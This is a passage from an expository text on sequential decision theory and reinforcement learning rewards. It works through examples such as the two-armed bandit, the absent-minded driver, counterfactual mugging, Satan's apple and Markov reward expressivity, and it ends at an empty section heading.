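A person who makes several choices in a row is like a player in a game, because the result of what she does now depends on what she will do later. Suppose a gambler has two pulls on a two-armed machine. The first arm pays 0.6 every time. The second arm either always pays 1 or always pays 0, with equal probability, and one pull of it shows which.

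The best strategy for two rounds starts with the second arm, even though the first arm is better for a single round, where it pays 0.6 and the second pays 0.5 on average. If the second arm pays 1, she pulls it again and gets 2 in total. If it pays 0, she switches to the first arm and gets 0.6. This strategy pays 1.3 on average, while pulling the first arm twice pays 1.2.

### Counting later value

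The gambler's first choice agrees with the best plan once each arm's score includes what she can expect to earn afterwards:

| First pull | Average pay now | Average pay in the second round if she then chooses well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First arm | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Second arm | 0.5 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8 | 1.3 |

Trying the second arm earns her 0.1 less now, but what she learns is worth 0.2 later. The information is worth more when there are more rounds. With n rounds, she should try the second arm first whenever the first arm pays less than n/(n + 1), so with ten rounds she should try it even if the first arm pays 0.9.

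In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman turned this idea into a general method. Let V(s) be the highest expected total that she can still earn from situation s, where s includes everything she has learned so far. Then

V(s) = the maximum, over all actions a, of [expected pay from a now + expected V(next situation)].

*Bellman's principle of optimality* is that wherever the first choice of a best strategy leads, the remaining choices are a best strategy from there. This makes it possible to find a best strategy by *backward induction*, working backwards from the last choice. Nothing comes after the last round, so the gambler only has to compare immediate pay there. If the second arm paid 1, she should pull it again, and that situation is worth 1. If it paid 0, she should pull the first arm, and that situation is worth 0.6. She then uses these values to compare the arms in the first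 round.

Backward induction also takes far fewer comparisons than checking every strategy. Suppose there are five rounds, with two actions and two possible results in each. A strategy gives an action for each of the 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible sequences of earlier results, so there are 2³¹ strategies, or more than two billion. Backward induction needs only 341 comparisons, one for each possible history of actions and results.

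### Why a best strategy prescribes best actions

Suppose someone will observe x, which has probability P(x), and then act. The expected utility of a strategy δ is a sum with one term for each possible observation:

P(x₁) × (expected utility of δ(x₁) given x₁) + P(x₂) × (expected utility of δ(x₂) given x₂) + …

A strategy δ with the highest possible total prescribes a best action after every observation of positive probability, but may prescribe anything after an observation of probability zero. If another action had a higher expected utility than δ(x) by an amount g after some observation x of positive probability, then a strategy that took this action after x and otherwise copied δ would have a total higher by P(x) × g, so δ would not be best.

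In the inspector's problem, for example, if 10% of parts are faulty, the best strategy is to follow the test, scrapping flagged parts and shipping the rest. After a flag, the probability of a fault is 0.08/0.17, or about 47%, so shipping has an expected loss of 4.7 and scrapping 1.06. Without a flag, the probability is 2.4%, so shipping has an expected loss of 0.24 and scrapping 1.95. In both cases, the action with the lower expected loss after the test is the one she planned.

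Lim and Park call a criterion *dynamically consistent* if a person who chooses a strategy by it in advance still finds the prescribed action best after seeing the data. The proof above shows that expected utility has this property under three conditions:

- After observing x, she uses her earlier probabilities conditional on x.
- She remembers what she has observed and done, so that her strategy can give a separate instruction for each point at which she acts.
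- What she gets after x does not depend on what she would have done after a different observation. Otherwise, changing the action after x would also change other terms in the sum.

The same proof works for several choices in a row if "the rest of the strategy" replaces the single action. The converse is that choosing the best action at every point produces a best strategy. Backward induction proves this when there are finitely many choices, because it starts from the last choice.

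### A rule that picks the worse treatment

Minimax regret ranks each strategy by its highest regret in any state. It doesn't use a prior, so there is no probability distribution to update on the data. Applying the criterion again after the data arrive doesn't help either. If a trial of two treatments produces successes and failures under both, every pair of success rates strictly between 0 and 1 is still possible, so the worst cases are the same as before the trial and the data don't affect the choice.

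In *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, Stoye (2009) derived the strategy that minimizes the largest regret when a fair coin toss decides each patient's treatment. The new treatment gets one point for each patient who succeeds on it and each patient who fails on the old one. The strategy recommends the new treatment if it has points from more than half of the patients, and the old one if it has points from fewer than half.

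Suppose 550 of 1,000 patients recover under the old treatment and 99 of 100 under the new one. The new treatment gets 99 + 450 = 549 points, which is less than half of 1,100, or 550, so the rule recommends the old treatment, although 55% of patients recovered under it and 99% under the new one. Lim and Park, who take the example from Stoye, note that the difference of 44 percentage points has a standard error of only about 2.

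Before the trial, the rule makes sense. Let the success rates be μ₀ for the old treatment and μ₁ for the new one. A coin toss decides which treatment each patient gets, so each patient produces a point for the new treatment with probability

½μ₁ + ½(1 − μ₀) = ½ + ½(μ₁ − μ₀).

The chance of a wrong recommendation thus depends only on the difference between the two rates. The rule is almost never wrong when the difference is large, and a mistake does little harm when it is tiny. Regret is largest in between, at a difference of about 0.023, which is why every least favourable prior gives probability 1 to a difference of that size, in one direction or the other.

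Someone who really held such a prior would follow the rule after seeing the results. Suppose she thinks one treatment has a success rate of 51.15% and the other 48.85%, and that either is equally likely to be the better one. There are 549 points for the new treatment and 551 for the old, so the odds that the new one is better are (0.5115/0.4885)⁻², or about 0.91 to 1, which makes her 52% confident that the old treatment is better. But 99 successes in 100 patients would be almost impossible under either of the possibilities she allows, and a real doctor would conclude that both were wrong.

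The example is extreme, since fair coin tosses would divide 1,100 patients this unevenly with a probability below 10⁻¹⁸⁰. Stoye found that in many cases minimax regret nearly agrees with picking the treatment that did better. Lim and Park also found milder conflicts in real data. In a Saudi experiment, researchers told some men how many other men support women working outside the home, and offered all the men a job-matching service for their wives. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 informed men signed up, compared with 1 of the 16 others. Information gets 22 points from the 46 men, 7 for the informed men who signed up and 15 for the uninformed men who didn't. That is one fewer than half, so the rule favours withholding the information, while a conventional one-sided test favours providing it, with a p-value of 0.041. Lim and Park list 18 such subgroups, though some overlap and 16 reach significance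 only at the 10% level.

They propose criteria that a person can still accept after seeing the data. She assigns probabilities to the possible results of the trial, which may be easier than assigning them to the states. For each result, she decides which beliefs she would take seriously, such as all differences within a confidence interval, and finds the strategy's worst expected loss or regret under those beliefs. The strategy's score is the average of these worst values over the results. This average has a separate term for each result, so a best strategy must again prescribe a best action after each one. In the example, a 95% interval for the difference runs from about 40 to 48 percentage points. The new treatment has zero regret throughout that range, so she recommends it.

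Lim and Park compare this person to the economist Robert Strotz's *sophisticated* planner, who correctly foresees how she will judge matters later and plans accordingly. She gives up the original guarantee that her strategy has the smallest possible maximum regret over all states. This is a good trade for anyone who will look at the data before acting. The guarantee matters more to someone who must commit to a rule in advance, but even they could choose a rule that counts successes more sensibly when the two groups differ greatly in size.

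### A driver who cannot tell two exits apart

A man is driving home along a road with two exits. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0 to him, leaving at the second is worth 4, and passing both is worth 1. The exits look identical, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) reply to a series of papers about this problem, which they had introduced.

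The driver can't plan to continue at the first exit and leave at the second. He can only plan to continue with the same probability p at both. The value of such a plan is

0 × (1 − p) + 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the plan is worth 4/3. Always continuing is worth only 1 and always leaving is worth 0, so randomizing helps the driver. Randomizing couldn't lower the inspector's average risk, but the driver randomizes separately at each exit. He therefore sometimes continues at the first and leaves at the second, which he could never do under a definite plan. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) attributes the benefit to the higher powers of the probability, here p², in the expected utility.

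The puzzle is clearest if he cannot randomize. His best plan is to continue at both exits, for a value of 1. Under this plan he passes both exits, so when he reaches one, it seems equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving therefore seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. His plan now looks wrong, although he has learned nothing, since he always knew he would reach an exit. If he acts on this reasoning, he leaves at the first exit and gets 0.

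A similar problem arises if he can randomize. Under the best plan, he reaches the first exit for certain and the second with probability 2/3, so an exit in front of him is the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. Suppose he considers continuing with some new probability q from now on. This is worth

0.6 × (4q − 3q²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3q),

which is highest at q = 1/3, not 2/3. By this reasoning, the only plan he would never want to change is to continue with probability 4/9, and at the start that plan is worth only about 1.19.

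Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. At an exit, the driver decides only what to do there, not what to do at the other exit, and he knows that he would reason in the same way at both. He should therefore assume that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, and compare his two actions at this one:

- If he continues, and this is the first exit, he goes on to the second, where he can expect ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4 = 2. If this is the second exit, he gets 1. The average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.
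- If he leaves, the average is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.

The two actions are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Aumann and colleagues prove that the best plan always passes this test. Their reply also shows the flaw in the argument for 1/3, which assumes that if he is at the second exit, he passed the first one under the old plan. But he would have had the same thoughts at the first exit and changed his plan there.

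Piccione and Rubinstein were not convinced, and asked why the driver should treat a change of mind as a one-off that doesn't affect what he does later in identical circumstances. But this objection doesn't save the argument for 1/3, because if his choices at the two exits always match, he is in effect choosing p for the whole journey, and the best p is 2/3.

Their other objection is stronger. Nothing in the story guarantees that the driver can randomize, and if he can't, leaving still looks better by 2 to 1 even if he assumes that he will continue at the other exit. But he can't settle on leaving either, because if he expects to leave at every exit, this must be the first one, and he would do better to continue and leave at the next. He reaches a stable answer, which is to keep going, only if he evaluates his strategies from the start of the drive. Milano and Perea avoid the conflict by changing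 the story so that the driver is unsure whether he will be absent-minded at neither exit, at one of them or at both.

Testing a plan one exit at a time is also a poor way to find the best plan. Suppose that leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0 and passing both is worth 4. A driver who always leaves gets 1. If he continued once, he would leave at the next exit and get 0, so no single change helps him, even though always continuing is worth 4. The two friends who both go to the station when they would rather meet at the café are in the same position. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* reports that finding the best plan is computationally hard in general, and studies algorithms that look for plans no single change can improve. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that teams and artificial agents should at least measure any change by its effect on the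 expected result from the start. They also then don't need to form beliefs about being at a point their plan never reaches.

It is also odd that the best plan is worth 4/3 at the start but 1.6 at an exit, even though the driver was certain to reach one. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, explain a similar shift with a passenger in a car that leaves the road with probability ½ at each exit. For $30, the passenger can buy a ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At the start, the chance of this is ¼, so a ticket loses $5 on average. At an exit, the passenger's probability of passing both rises to ⅔ × ¼ + ⅓ × ½ = ⅓, so a ticket gains $3.33 on average. Both figures are correct. Someone who buys at every exit buys two tickets on every winning trip but only one on the half of trips that end at the first exit, and so earns an average of $5 a trip.

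### Paying after a lost coin toss

Even a person who updates correctly and remembers everything can also face a conflict between plan and action if her payoff depends on what she would have done in a case that never arose. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a being called Omega, which never lies and predicts people's choices perfectly. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks a woman for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid after tails. She first hears about the arrangement after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for the money.

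Before the toss, a disposition to pay is worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950 dollars,

and a disposition to refuse is worth nothing. After tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. The earlier proof does not apply, because changing what she does after tails also changes what she receives after heads.

The orthodox answer is that she should take the action with the highest expected utility given everything she knows. She knows that the coin landed tails, so she should keep her money. Someone who gives this answer can agree that she would have been wise to commit herself before the toss, for example by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused to pay. But in Nesov's story she never had the chance.

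Under *updateless* decision theory, she should instead follow the strategy that was best by the probabilities she had before the observation. She uses the observation to look up what that strategy prescribes, but not to rank the strategies again. The best strategy includes paying after tails, so she pays. One reader of Nesov's post argues that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays has to pay when the time comes.

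The case for paying is even stronger if Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid after the opposite result. Someone who always pays then gains $9,900 every time, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. But the orthodox argument still applies, because once the coin has landed, the $10,000 depends only on what the person would have done after the other result, so refusing saves them $100.

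Another reader offers an everyday version. A neighbour spends $100 to buy you one of the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize. The ticket loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Many people would pay him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But as other readers point out, this is weak evidence about the Omega case, because paying the neighbour also helps to keep a friend and encourage such favours in future.

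A harder problem for the updateless answer is how much of what the woman has learned she should set aside. Suppose there might also be a being called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If she will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a disposition to pay is better only if 4,950 × (1 − p) > 10,000 × p, or p is below about 0.33. One defender replies that No-mega is irrelevant because she has met Omega. But she has also seen the coin land tails, and the updateless answer requires her to set that aside. So its supporters need a principle for deciding which facts to take for granted when ranking strategies.

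The $4,950 is a good reason for anyone who expects to meet Omega, and can still choose her dispositions, to become disposed to pay. It is a reason to pay after tails only if the ranking she would have made before the toss should override the one she makes now, and the two sides disagree about whether it should.

### Satan's apple

Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She can take finitely many without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. She cares most about staying and, after that, about eating as much apple as possible. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, point out that whatever she does about the other pieces, she does better to take the first one. If she takes finitely many others, she can eat one more and still stay. If she takes infinitely many others,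 she has to leave anyway, so she may as well eat one more. The same is true of every piece, but taking them all is much worse than taking none.

With finitely many pieces and no penalty for taking them all, this could not happen. Some complete choice would be best, and it would have to be taking everything, because adding a missing piece would improve any other choice. With infinitely many pieces, no complete choice is best, because a million and one pieces are better than a million. Since there is no best strategy here, it is still true that a best strategy prescribes best actions. But the reverse claim, that choosing the best action at every point leads to a best strategy, fails. Backward induction can't help, because there is no last piece to start from.

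*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* attributes the puzzle to a sudden drop in utility at the limit. For example, taking the first n pieces might have a utility of 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows, while taking every piece has a utility of −10. If taking every piece had a utility of 1 instead, it would be the best strategy and there would be no puzzle.

If Eve has to decide about all the pieces at once, she should simply take some large finite number. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality does not always require the dominant option for each part of an infinite choice. It is harder to say what she should do if she decides about one piece at a time, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. She has four possible ways of choosing, which also lead to different results in the earlier problems:

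| Way of choosing | Two-armed machine | Omega's request after tails | Satan's apple, one piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind oneself in advance | Second arm first | Pays, if she could commit before the toss | Stops after a finite number |
| Plan with one's later choices in view | Second arm first | Keeps the $100 | Takes every piece, unless taking one affects later choices |
| Follow the best or a good plan resolutely | Second arm first | Pays | Stops after a finite number |
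| Choose afresh, looking only at the present choice | First arm | Keeps the $100 | Takes every piece |

Taking later choices into account is enough for the gambler, and it also prevents some disasters in infinite problems. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine a man in Purgatory who can earn two days in Heaven by first spending a day in Hell. Each evening, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. He always accepts, so he stays in Hell forever. His mistake is to judge each deal without considering which deals he will accept later.

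Eve can still lose the Garden if she asks that question. If she thinks that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the others, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. But if she is sure that her present choice won't affect later ones, she should treat those as fixed, and taking the piece is better whatever they are. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that in the second case she is rationally required to take every piece. They compare her to infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. No adviser can influence the others, so each does best for her by recommending that she take his piece.

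Binding herself to take exactly a million pieces would solve the problem, but only if the commitment is completely reliable. Suppose that after the first million she still has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each further piece. Because there are infinitely many pieces, she will then take infinitely many of them with probability 1.

Following a plan resolutely means making the same plan without any such device and then sticking to it. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this. After a million pieces, Eve is free to take another and has a compelling reason to, since one more piece is better than none. They conclude that rational people who end up like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

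Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues against excusing a decision rule in this way. The excuse seems too broad. The job candidate with cyclic preferences could also have avoided paying the dean if she could have bound herself to refuse every offer. If inability to bind oneself is a complete excuse, the money she loses is no evidence that her preferences are irrational.

Resolute choice is easiest to defend when it never requires acting against a preference. Thornley's flat-hunter never has to do so, because she only has to remember which flats she has refused. Eve would have to, since stopping at a million pieces means refusing one she would rather have. But if she can follow a plan simply by deciding to, she has a good reason to do so here, because she loses only a little apple with each piece she refuses and loses the Garden if she takes them all.

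## Which rankings of strategies follow from scoring outcomes

The inspector ranked her strategies by their losses on single parts, and the gambler ranked hers by the payouts from single pulls. Scoring individual outcomes like these can't produce every ranking of strategies, but it can make almost any one strategy rank highest. We therefore learn very little about an agent from the fact that it maximizes some function.

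### Scoring one step at a time

In *reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning, an agent passes through a series of situations and chooses an action in each. (The field calls a situation a "state". Unlike the inspector, the agent can see the current state.) A *Markov reward* is a number for each step that depends only on the current situation, the action and the next situation. A strategy's value is the expected sum of its rewards. Later rewards usually count for less. For example, a reward might count 90% as much as it would have one step earlier.

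*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a very simple goal that no Markov reward can express. Suppose a woman walks to work every morning and home every evening, either by the river or by the road. She wants a change of scenery, so she accepts only two strategies: river in the morning and road in the evening, or the reverse. Let the rewards for river and road be a and b in the morning, and c and d in the evening. If each trip counts 90% as much as the one before, the mornings have a total weight of 5.26 and the evenings 4.74.

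| Morning | Evening | Value |
|---|---|---|
| River | Road | 5.26a + 4.74d |
| Road | River | 5.26b + 4.74c |
| River | River | 5.26a + 4.74c |
| Road | Road | 5.26b + 4.74d |

The values of the two acceptable strategies add up to 5.26(a + b) + 4.74(c + d), and so do the values of the other two. If both acceptable strategies had the highest value V, the other two values would also add up to 2V. Since neither of those can exceed V, both would equal V, and all four strategies would be optimal. It is also impossible for both acceptable strategies to score higher than the other two, because their values would then have a higher sum.

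The two sums are equal because morning and evening alternate whatever she does, but the conclusion doesn't depend on this. If both acceptable strategies are optimal, then either route is optimal in the morning and either is optimal in the evening, and any combination of optimal choices is an optimal strategy. Abel and colleagues state that no discount factor or other way of moving between the two situations would help.

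Some goals fail only under the stricter definition of success. If the woman wants to see the river at least once a day, three strategies are acceptable, and no reward makes exactly those three optimal. But a reward of one point for each river trip ranks all three above always taking the road, with values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74 compared with 0.

When actions do affect the next situation, the values can still constrain each other. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, consider an example that amounts to a robot with two rooms. It starts in either room with equal probability, chooses at each step which room to be in next, and has a discount factor of 0.5. Its four strategies are always going to room A, always going to room B, staying put, and switching rooms at every step. For any Markov reward, their values satisfy

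V(always A) + V(always B) = 1.5 × V(stay) + 0.5 × V(switch).

No reward can rank "always A" and "always B" above both of the other strategies. Skalse and colleagues found that rewards can produce only six of the 12 strict orders that put "always B" above "always A".

Abel and colleagues also describe a different kind of failure. Suppose the woman's employer has a night shift that she never works. Two strategies that differ only in which route she would take at night produce the same trips, so every reward gives them the same value. This matters much less than the first failure. A museum may prefer a guard who would raise the alarm in a fire, and a large enough reward for raising the alarm can express that preference if a fire has any chance of happening.

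### Testing whether a reward exists

A strategy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, and each weight is the expected, discounted number of times that the strategy takes a given step. The weights don't depend on the rewards. Every demand on the ranking is therefore a linear inequality in which the rewards are the unknowns. *Linear programming*, a standard method for optimizing under such inequalities, can then find suitable rewards or show that there are none:

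1. List the acceptable strategies and their neighbours, which are the unacceptable strategies that differ from an acceptable one in a single situation.
2. Require all acceptable strategies to have the same value, and every neighbour's value to be lower by at least ε.
3. Keep the rewards within fixed limits and choose them to make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, the rewards express the goal. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

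In the walking example, "river, then road" must score at least ε higher than "river both ways", and "road, then river" must score at least ε higher than "road both ways". Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so ε can't be positive.

Checking the neighbours is enough because changing a strategy's action in one situation at a time can make it optimal without lowering its value at any step. A path from an unacceptable strategy to an acceptable optimum has to pass through a neighbour, and every neighbour is worse than every acceptable strategy, so the unacceptable strategy is worse too. The test runs in polynomial time, so it stays manageable as the problem grows. But Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem is NP-hard if the rewards have to come from a short list, such as 0 and 1, so there is probably no fast method for it.

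The test covered small environments, by default with four situations and three actions, and used 200 random sets of acceptable strategies for each setting. In nearly all settings, a Markov reward could express only some of the sets. The share it could express fell as the sets grew larger and as the strategies in them became less alike.

Random sets are a harsh test, however, because no reward can make two strategies the only optimal ones unless they differ in just one situation. With four situations and three actions, only eight of a strategy's 80 possible partners meet this condition. Task designers rarely want two unrelated strategies and nothing else, so the experiment doesn't show how often they will run into the problem. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), a survey of ways to represent goals, restates the theorem as if every finite environment had an inexpressible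 set. That is too strong, because with only one situation, rewards for actions can make any set of actions optimal.

Different rewards can also produce the same ranking. Suppose we give each situation a number Φ(situation) and add γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount factor. Over an endless series of steps, all the added terms cancel except −Φ(first situation), so every strategy's value changes by the same amount. To show why the subtraction is necessary, Abel and Ho describe a runner who rewards herself whenever she beats the previous day's time. Unless she also loses points for getting slower, her best strategy is to repeatedly slow down and then improve again.

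### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. They treat a goal as a ranking of lotteries over *histories*, which are finite sequences of steps. One strategy is at least as good as another if, for every length from some point on, it produces at least as good a lottery over histories of that length.

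If the ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives each history h a utility u(h). The reward for a step can then be the change it makes to the utility of the history so far. So these four axioms are enough to represent the ranking with rewards if the reward may depend on the whole past.

A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Bowling and colleagues state it as indifference between certain lotteries, but it is easier to read in terms of utilities. For every step t there must be a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for any continuations A and B,

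u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

So a step may weaken a preference between two continuations but may not reverse it. If B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, the equation becomes

u(t, then A) = u(t) + γ(t) × u(A).

This is a discounted sum in which u(t) is the reward for the step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking satisfies all five axioms exactly when a Markov reward and a discount of this form exist.

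The woman who wants a change of scenery violates the fifth axiom. She prefers the road in the evening after a river morning, and the river after a road morning. To satisfy the axiom, she would have to prefer each evening route to the other, because γ(t) can't be negative. The night-shift ranking instead conflicts with the assumption that strategies are equally good if they produce the same lottery over histories.

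She can solve her problem by treating "evening after a river morning" and "evening after a road morning" as different situations. Giving one point for every change of route then works. In principle a situation can include the entire past, but the number of situations doubles with each trip she has to remember.

Memory doesn't help with goals that violate the other axioms. Suppose a taxi firm wants the highest earnings for which the expected number of late arrivals is at most one a day. It can choose among three plans:

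| Plan | Daily earnings | Expected late arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0 |
| B | 1,000 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The firm prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But an even chance of B or C earns 500 on average with one expected late arrival, while an even chance of A or C earns only 250. The firm therefore prefers the mixture that contains B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and say that such constrained objectives don't always fit their notion of a goal. But the taxi firm's target seems like an ordinary goal, so the reward hypothesis looks false as a claim about everything people mean by goals.

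A group's preferences can violate transitivity even when each member's preferences are transitive. In an example from *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), two thirds of the pooled judgements favour answer 1 over answer 2, two thirds favour 2 over 3, and two thirds favour 3 over 1. Three people with the rankings 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 would produce this cycle, and no single reward can reproduce it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the five-axiom theorem but questions whether it covers the goals of living things. It takes their ultimate goal to be surviving long enough to replicate.

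### More than one reward

Several rewards together can express goals that a single reward can't. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, sets a lower limit for each reward and accepts a strategy if it meets all the limits. In the walking example, the first reward gives 1 point for each river trip and the second subtracts 1 point. The limits are 2 and −8, so the discounted number of river trips must be between 2 and 8. The four strategies have totals of 0, 4.74, 5.26 and 10, so only the two acceptable ones, with totals of 4.74 and 5.26, meet both limits.

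Miura proves that this method works for any set of non-randomizing strategies, as long as no acceptable strategy takes every step exactly as often as an unacceptable one. If we plot strategies by how often they take each step, every strategy that never randomizes is a corner of the resulting shape, so one reward and its limit can exclude one unwanted corner without excluding the others.

But the method can't exclude every strategy that randomizes. If the woman tosses a coin before each trip, her discounted number of river trips is 5 on average, so she passes, although she takes the same route both ways on half of all days. Adding more rewards wouldn't help, because her expected number of each kind of step is exactly halfway between those of the two acceptable strategies, so she meets any limits that they both meet.

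Another approach is to rank the rewards by priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner. If a ranking of lotteries satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except continuity, it matches a list of expected utilities compared in order, with each later one used only to break ties. The paper considers a disaster so bad that any lottery that risks it is worse than any lottery that doesn't. If continuity holds among the safe outcomes, two numbers are enough to rank the lotteries. The agent first minimizes the chance of disaster, then uses ordinary utility to choose between equally safe options.

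They also show that rewards can build up this pair of numbers step by step, provided that past events don't change preferences about the future. The best strategies then keep many convenient properties of the single-reward case, and constrained objectives like the taxi firm's lose those properties. The weakness is that the second number would hardly ever matter, because almost everything an agent does slightly changes the chance of disaster, so exact ties would be rare.

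### Every strategy is best for some function

Rewards can single out one strategy, though they may fail to single out a pair. Skalse and colleagues give a score of 0 to every choice the strategy might make and −1 to every other choice. The strategy's total is then 0, the highest possible. If the strategy never randomizes, any strategy that ever acts differently has a negative expected total.

The construction works for any behaviour. The job candidate who pays the dean $60 to get back her original contract maximizes a function that gives 0 to each of her trades and −1 to each refusal. A stone maximizes a function that gives −1 to moving. If such functions count, Arbital's warning about people whose behaviour fits no utility function would apply to nobody. The claim that an agent maximizes a utility function would rule out no behaviour, and it would predict none, because writing down the function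 requires knowing the strategy first.

This is the *triviality objection*. It shows how much money-pump arguments depend on what may receive a score, though it doesn't refute them. The candidate's behaviour is a mistake only if she cares about contracts and money and not about the act of trading.

One reply is to limit the function's domain. Suppose the score depends only on the robot's current room, with x for A and y for B. Always going to A is then worth 1.5x + 0.5y, always going to B is worth 0.5x + 1.5y, and staying put and switching are each worth x + y. Switching at every step is best only if x = y, and then all four strategies tie. So a robot that keeps switching doesn't maximize any function of this kind unless the function scores both rooms equally. But a night watchman who keeps switching rooms has an obvious purpose, which scores for rooms can't represent. A limit on the domain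 therefore needs a reason, such as Broome's test of which differences make it rational to prefer one outcome to another.

Another possible restriction is that the utility function must be simple compared with the behaviour it explains. "Win the game" is much shorter than a full account of what a strong chess player does in every position, whereas a list of zeros and minus ones is about as long as the strategy it copies. If the function only had to be simple in itself, a stone would count as goal-directed, because "don't move" is a very simple goal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a definition by Vanessa Kosoy that weights each utility function by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Applying this definition requires searching through all utility functions, which nobody can do in full.

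### Testing a function by its predictions

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how well a utility function predicts what a system does. Suppose a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To predict this from the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese, they allow for agents that pursue it imperfectly. They find the most random strategy that achieves each level of success, then keep the one that predicts the mouse best.

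Here the best prediction is an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. Under the logarithmic rule, it has an expected score of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a prediction of 50%. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. This would be 0 for a mouse that moved at random and 0.69 for one that always went towards the cheese. It would also be 0.69 for a mouse that always ran away from the cheese, because the measure captures whether the mouse's success or failure is unlikely to be an accident. Multiplying the utilities by a constant or adding a constant to them doesn't change the result.

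When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a chosen class of functions for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. The triviality objection applies again if the class is too large. If the class contained Skalse and colleagues' function for each strategy, every system that never randomizes would get the highest possible score.

New situations are a better test. A function that values cheese predicts where the mouse will go when somebody moves the cheese, but a list of the mouse's past turns doesn't. Abel and Ho describe a similar psychology experiment in which researchers move the water in a maze. If a rat soon stops running to the old place, the researchers take this as evidence that it has a goal and not just a habit.

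Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because each depends on how researchers describe the agent and its goals. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that stops its hunger. A tennis player who wins may have wanted just to win, or to win by a certain margin. Further experiments can distinguish any two of these descriptions, but researchers can always add another condition to the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measures capture only how well a formal model fits a system.

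The answer does depend on the class of functions. But once researchers agree on a class and a set of situations, how well each function predicts is a matter of fact. "The mouse wants cheese" can then be false, which is enough to answer the triviality objection.

### What should receive a score

A larger domain allows more rankings, but it also makes the claim that an agent maximizes something less informative:

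| What receives a score | Something no score can do | Can any single strategy be best? |
|---|---|---|
| The current room | Make "switch" the only best strategy | no |
| Each step | Make exactly the two "change of scenery" strategies best | yes |
| Each complete history | Rank a random mixture above everything in it | yes |
| Each strategy | Represent some rankings of infinitely many strategies | yes |

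Scoring strategies directly can even give different scores to the woman's two plans for a night shift she never works. But it doesn't help to find a good strategy. The five-round problem has two billion strategies, and each would need its own score, whereas scores for single steps make backward induction possible.

The domain also determines whether the favoured behaviour or the favoured outcome stays the same when the environment changes. In an example adapted from Abel and colleagues, a robot is instructed to press button 1 in room 1 and button 2 in room 2. In one building, button 1 keeps it in its current room and button 2 moves it to the other, so following the instructions leaves it in room 1. In a second building the buttons' effects are swapped, so it ends up in room 2. No single set of scores for rooms favours following the instructions in both buildings, but giving a point for each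 instructed press does. A robot scored on being in room 1 should instead press different buttons in the two buildings.

### Utility without complete worlds

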